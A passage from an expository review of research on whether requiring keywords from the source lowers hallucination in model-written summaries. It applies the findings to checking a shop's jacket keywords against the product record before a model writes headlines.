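Results are also good when the seller supplies the words. *Design Your Ad* told its model to use only words from the seller's list of selling points, and people judged 98.2% of its texts accurate and fluent. Three general language models scored between 97.0% and 99.6% in the same test. But when the words come from a job description, nobody has checked them against the applicant's history.

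None of these studies varies the number of required keywords while keeping the source the same. Liu and colleagues did not strictly enforce their single keyword, because more than half of the keywords were longer than 15 characters and would have filled at least half of a headline. Chen and colleagues describe human-written product titles as often stuffed with keywords, and their more concise titles got more clicks for 60.2% of products. But the new titles also differed in style, and the comparison measured clicks rather than accuracy.

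## Requiring only keywords that the source supports

Requiring keywords that come from the source, rather than from outsiders such as employers and shoppers, can lower hallucination, because a supported word can replace one the model would have made up. Most of the evidence comes from summaries written by models from 2020 to 2023, which were much weaker than current ones.

### Adding what a draft left out

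In *Constrained Abstractive Summarization*, Mao, Ren and colleagues (2020) had a model draft a summary of a news article. A separate program chose up to three key phrases from the article and dropped any that were already in the draft. The model then wrote a new summary using a form of beam search that prevents the text from ending until it contains every remaining phrase.

One draft summary described a man from Carmarthenshire appealing for help to find a colony of rare spiders. Requiring the keyword "Cardiff", which the program had taken from the article, corrected the place. Three expert annotators compared 50 drafts with their constrained versions and judged the constrained version better in 34% of cases, similar in 52% and worse in 14%. However, a summary could count as better either for correcting an error or for adding information from the human-written summary, so hallucination fell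 in fewer than 34% of cases.

Requiring a keyword may also correct only that word. In a summary of a crime story, requiring "three" changed the number of attackers from two to three, but the summary still placed the attack in Glasgow. The human-written summary placed it in Edinburgh. Mao and colleagues count this case as a success.

In another experiment, the researchers took the missing names from human-written summaries in XSum, the collection of BBC articles in which Maynez and colleagues found so much outside information. The missing names averaged 4.01 tokens per summary, but only 0.80 when limited to words that occur in the article. Requiring all the names raised word overlap with the human summaries from 38.9 to 46.9, while requiring only the supported ones raised it to 40.8. A developer who judged keyword lists by word overlap would choose the list that is mostly unsupported.

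### Planning with entity chains

In Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, the model writes its own list of names, dates and numbers before it writes the summary. This list is called an entity chain. For a document d, the model first generates the chain c and then the summary s:

p(c, s | d) = p(c | d) · p(s | c, d)

Software can pause the model after it writes the entity chain, delete every entity that does not occur in the document, and have the model write the summary from the shorter chain.

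The researchers tested this on XSum and separated the articles that contain every entity in the human-written summary from those that do not.

| | All entities in article: full chain | All entities in article: after deletion | Some missing: full chain | Some missing: after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary entities found in the article | 75.1% | 94.3% | 35.7% | 74.6% |
| Faithfulness rated by people (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 4.09 | 3.31 | 3.53 |
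| Entity match with the human summary | 63.0 | 64.4 | 52.1 | 33.7 |

Deletion greatly increased the share of entities that came from the article, but the human ratings changed little, and neither change was statistically significant. Each rating covers only 50 articles. When the researchers also removed training examples with outside entities, the rating for the harder articles reached 3.85, significantly better than 3.31.

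Writing a chain did not help by itself. The ordinary Pegasus model, which writes no chain, took 80.0% of its entities from the article in the easier group and 36.1% in the harder one, slightly more than the planning model did before deletion. *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025) likewise found that small language models hallucinated at similar rates with and without planning. A plan seems useful mainly because software can check it before the model writes the text.

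### Changing only the list

Ravaut, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested keyword support most directly, in *PromptSum*. Their system also lists entities first, then includes the list in the model's input for the summary. They selected the test documents whose lists contained at least one entity that was not in the document. The same model then summarised each one twice, once with the original list and once without the unsupported entities.

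| Dataset | Documents with an unsupported entity in the list | Hallucinated entities, original list | Hallucinated entities, filtered list | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 44.9% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 75.9% |
| SAMSum (chat conversations) | 67.2% | 22.2% | 14.0% | 36.9% |
| XSum (BBC news) | 63.7% | 73.7% | 59.6% | 19.1% |
| BillSum (US bills) | 96.7% | 35.1% | 33.8% | 3.7% |

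The middle columns give the share of summary entities that do not occur in the document. Filtering lowered this share in all four datasets, but by very different amounts.

On BillSum, the model often left out entities on its list. When Ravaut and colleagues asked for a single entity chosen at random from the bill, it appeared in only 53.2% of summaries, so removing an entity from the list would not change much. On XSum, the model followed its list much better, including all the entities from the human-written summary 89.3% of the time when they were listed. But the model could still use a name that had been removed from the list, and it was trained on journalists' summaries full of facts that weren't in the articles. That probably explains why most of the hallucinated entities remained.

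The filtered lists were also shorter, so some of the reduction in hallucination could come from having fewer required words. Ravaut and colleagues did not test this by removing the same number of supported entities. Word overlap with the human summaries fell by one to two points in every dataset. The hallucination measure also covers only entities, so it would miss a false claim about a real one.

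### Coverage in the opposite direction

Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control*, use "coverage" for something almost opposite to keyword coverage:

entity coverage precision = summary entities that occur in the source ÷ all entities in the summary

Unlike keyword coverage, which measures how many of the listed keywords appear in the text, this formula measures how much of the text came from the source. If the jacket's keywords count as entities, the two scores rank the accurate and false headlines in opposite order.

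| Headline | Keyword coverage | Entity coverage precision |
|---|---|---|
| Men's nylon jacket with hood | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| Waterproof jacket in recycled nylon, with hood | 4/4 | 2/4 |
| Jacket with nylon lining and hood | 2/4 | 2/2 |

Zhang and colleagues calculated this precision for every human-written summary in their training data and sorted the summaries into three groups of roughly equal size. They put a label for low, medium or high precision in front of each source document, so the model learned what kind of summary went with each label. When they tested the model, they always used the "high" label.

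On XSum, this raised precision from 54.1% to 59.4%, while the "low" label gave 51.3%. In a sample of 50 articles, human judges found 28% of the summaries fully faithful, up from 15%. The summaries mentioned about as many entities as before, so the gains did not come from mentioning fewer.

A summary can also score well by copying from the article. A version of the model without summarisation training reached 92.6% precision on XSum, but it mostly copied and its summaries were poor.

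### Filtering the jacket's keywords

For the shop, these experiments suggest checking the keyword list against the record before the model writes anything.

| Keyword | Entry in the record | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nylon | "nylon shell" | Require it |
| Hood | "hood" | Require it |
| Waterproof | None | Report it to the shop as unsupported |
| Recycled | None | Report it to the shop as unsupported |

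The prompt then requires only "nylon" and "hood" in the headline. It should probably include the whole entry, "nylon shell", to show which part is nylon. Leaving out the other two keywords seems safer than listing them as words to avoid. In the translation experiment by Wu, Court and Elsner, most models often used a definition even when the prompt told them to ignore it.

The report to the shop serves the same purpose as an escape value, but it keeps "not stated" out of the headline. If someone learns that the jacket is waterproof, the shop can correct the record and run the procedure again.

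After the model writes the headline, a checker should split it into claims and compare each one with the record, including claims unrelated to the keywords. If the headline fails this check, the software can generate another, but it should keep the same filtered keyword list.

The accurate headline includes every keyword on the filtered list, so a developer could use the coverage score in training or to choose between drafts without rewarding the two false claims.

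No published experiment seems to have tested this whole procedure on a current frontier model. The closest recent evidence is Usman's test with forms, in which GPT-5.5 stopped inventing answers when it could use an escape value. This suggests that removing an impossible requirement can help even a strong model.

In *Key-Element-Informed sLLM Tuning for Document Summarization*, Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024) marked names and one key sentence in each source and trained Llama 2 7B, an older chat model, to include them in its summary. ChatGPT, used as the judge, counted 60% fewer hallucinations per dialogue in these summaries than in those from a version with ordinary training. But the count covered only 20 dialogues, and the new instructions also included a request for accuracy, which may have helped. On news articles, an automatic score for consistency with the source fell slightly, from 0.933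 to 0.923.

### Wrong relations and invented details

A model can still write a false sentence when the source supports every keyword. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an article about an approved Ebola vaccine and a COVID-19 vaccine that was unlikely to be ready that year. A summary stated that a vaccine for Ebola was unlikely to be ready. The article mentions both Ebola and the delay, but the delay concerned the COVID-19 vaccine. The headline "Jacket with nylon lining and hood" has the same fault.

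Requiring a keyword that the source supports can still cause a factual error. In one example from Mao and colleagues, the draft correctly stated that Prince Charles and the Duchess of Cornwall would travel to Australia. The software did not match "Camilla" to the duchess, so it treated the name as missing and required it. In the new summary, the couple were making their first trip "since their son camilla was born in november".

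Zhang and colleagues tested a method that replaces unsupported names in a finished summary with names of the same type from the source. The share of summaries with unsupported content fell from 54% to 48%, but the share with content that contradicted the source rose from 39% to 57%. Checking only for names missing from the source would have shown an improvement and missed the increase in contradictions.

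A model can invent details to connect keywords that the source supports. *Stick to Facts* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examines product descriptions written by an older type of neural network than today's language models. The keywords were attributes that sellers had selected for their own products, but 48% of the descriptions from one standard system were unfaithful.

One system described a Prada backpack as having a flap with a good anti-theft effect. The researchers' improved system described a smooth zip instead, and they call this description faithful, apparently because the human-written one also mentions a zip. But the keywords include neither a flap nor a zip. The zip was correct, but the input didn't support it, just as the jacket's record doesn't support a hood that folds into the collar. Only a check of the finished text against the record would find unsupported details like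 these.

### What filtering costs

The headline then covers fewer of the keywords on the shop's original list, so it may not appear when somebody searches for "waterproof jacket". If the jacket isn't waterproof, the shop loses visits from people who would have been disappointed, but if it is, the shop loses real customers until it corrects the product record.

The support check also makes mistakes. Suppose a shop checks 1,000 keywords, the records support 900 of them, and the checker misjudges 10% of the supported keywords and 10% of the unsupported ones.

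| | Required in headlines | Reported as unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported keywords | 810 | 90 |
| Unsupported keywords | 10 | 90 |

Unsupported keywords now make up 1.2% of the required ones instead of 10%. However, half of the keywords reported as unsupported do have support. The 10 unsupported keywords that got through are a more serious problem than these false alarms because the model must use them. The same checker would probably repeat its mistakes on the finished headlines, so the final check should use a different method or a person.

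An error rate of 10% may also be optimistic. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models were the best automatic checkers in most studies of summaries, but that one study found minimal correlation between their scores and human judgement. Checking "hood" against a short product record should be easier than checking a news summary. Judging whether "water-repellent coating" supports "waterproof" is a harder check than "hood".

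A fact that the filter correctly identifies as missing from the source may still be true. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, research on summaries found that more than half of the hallucinated entities were factually correct. Maynez and colleagues found a far smaller share of correct additions, perhaps because the studies tested different systems and counted different things. The details of a jacket are harder to guess than public facts about people in the news, so a shop should expect fewer additions to be correct by chance.

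A filter can remove a true detail, as an example from Narayan and colleagues shows. According to the human-written summary, a footballer called Leahy had joined Walsall on a two-year contract. The model's entity chain included "two", but the software deleted it because the article did not contain the number. The model then wrote that Leahy had joined "on a free transfer". A version trained on filtered data wrote "for an undisclosed fee". These statements contradict each other, so at least one model had replaced a true detail with a false one.

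### Choosing sentences after generation

Developers can also balance coverage and faithfulness after the model has written several drafts. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, split the drafts into sentences and choose the best combination within a sentence limit. In its general form, the method looks for the set of at most B sentences with the highest total score:

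total score = sum of (a × coverage + b × support) − c × repetition

Here a, b and c are weights. "Coverage" is how well a sentence represents the source, measured by word overlap, so an unsupported keyword does not raise coverage just by being on a keyword list. "Support" is an automatic checker's estimate of whether the source backs the sentence. The main experiments used a variant that also favours varied sentences and fills the whole limit.

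Changing the weights for coverage, support and avoiding repetition shifts the balance among them. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B on groups of news articles.

| Weights | Overlap with human summary | Support score from the checker used for selection | Support score from another checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 30.9 | 73.8 | 66.9 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 30.4 | 78.2 | 68.9 |
| 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 29.6 | 79.3 | 69.8 |

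Putting more weight on support raised both support scores and reduced overlap only slightly. The third column partly measures how well the method satisfies its own checker, so the smaller gain in the last column is a better guide to how much support improved.

Selection made a larger difference when compared with using a single draft. In the main test on groups of articles, the other checker's score rose from 59.0 to 72.6, while single-word overlap with the human summaries fell from 38.8 to 32.2. The improvement was smaller for single articles, and one of the five faithfulness measures did not improve significantly for Llama, while another was slightly but not significantly lower.

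With a limit of three sentences, selected summaries from the model BART averaged 63 words, against 53 for its ordinary summaries, so the method did not work simply by shortening the text. People preferred the selected summary in 61 of 100 comparisons and the ordinary one in 26. They also rated the selected summaries as more consistent with the source (4.47 against 4.03 out of 5), although only one person judged each pair.

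A shop would have to change the method before using it for product descriptions. The variant in the main experiments fills its sentence limit even if the remaining sentences have weak support. It also rescales the support scores within each group of drafts, so the best-supported sentence gets the top score even if the record does not support it. It would be safer to discard sentences below a fixed support score, then choose among the rest for coverage, and accept a shorter description if too few are left.

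Choosing among drafts also cannot add a fact that all of them left out. If none mentions the hood, the software has to request another draft with "hood" as a required keyword. Requiring that word is safe because the record supports it.
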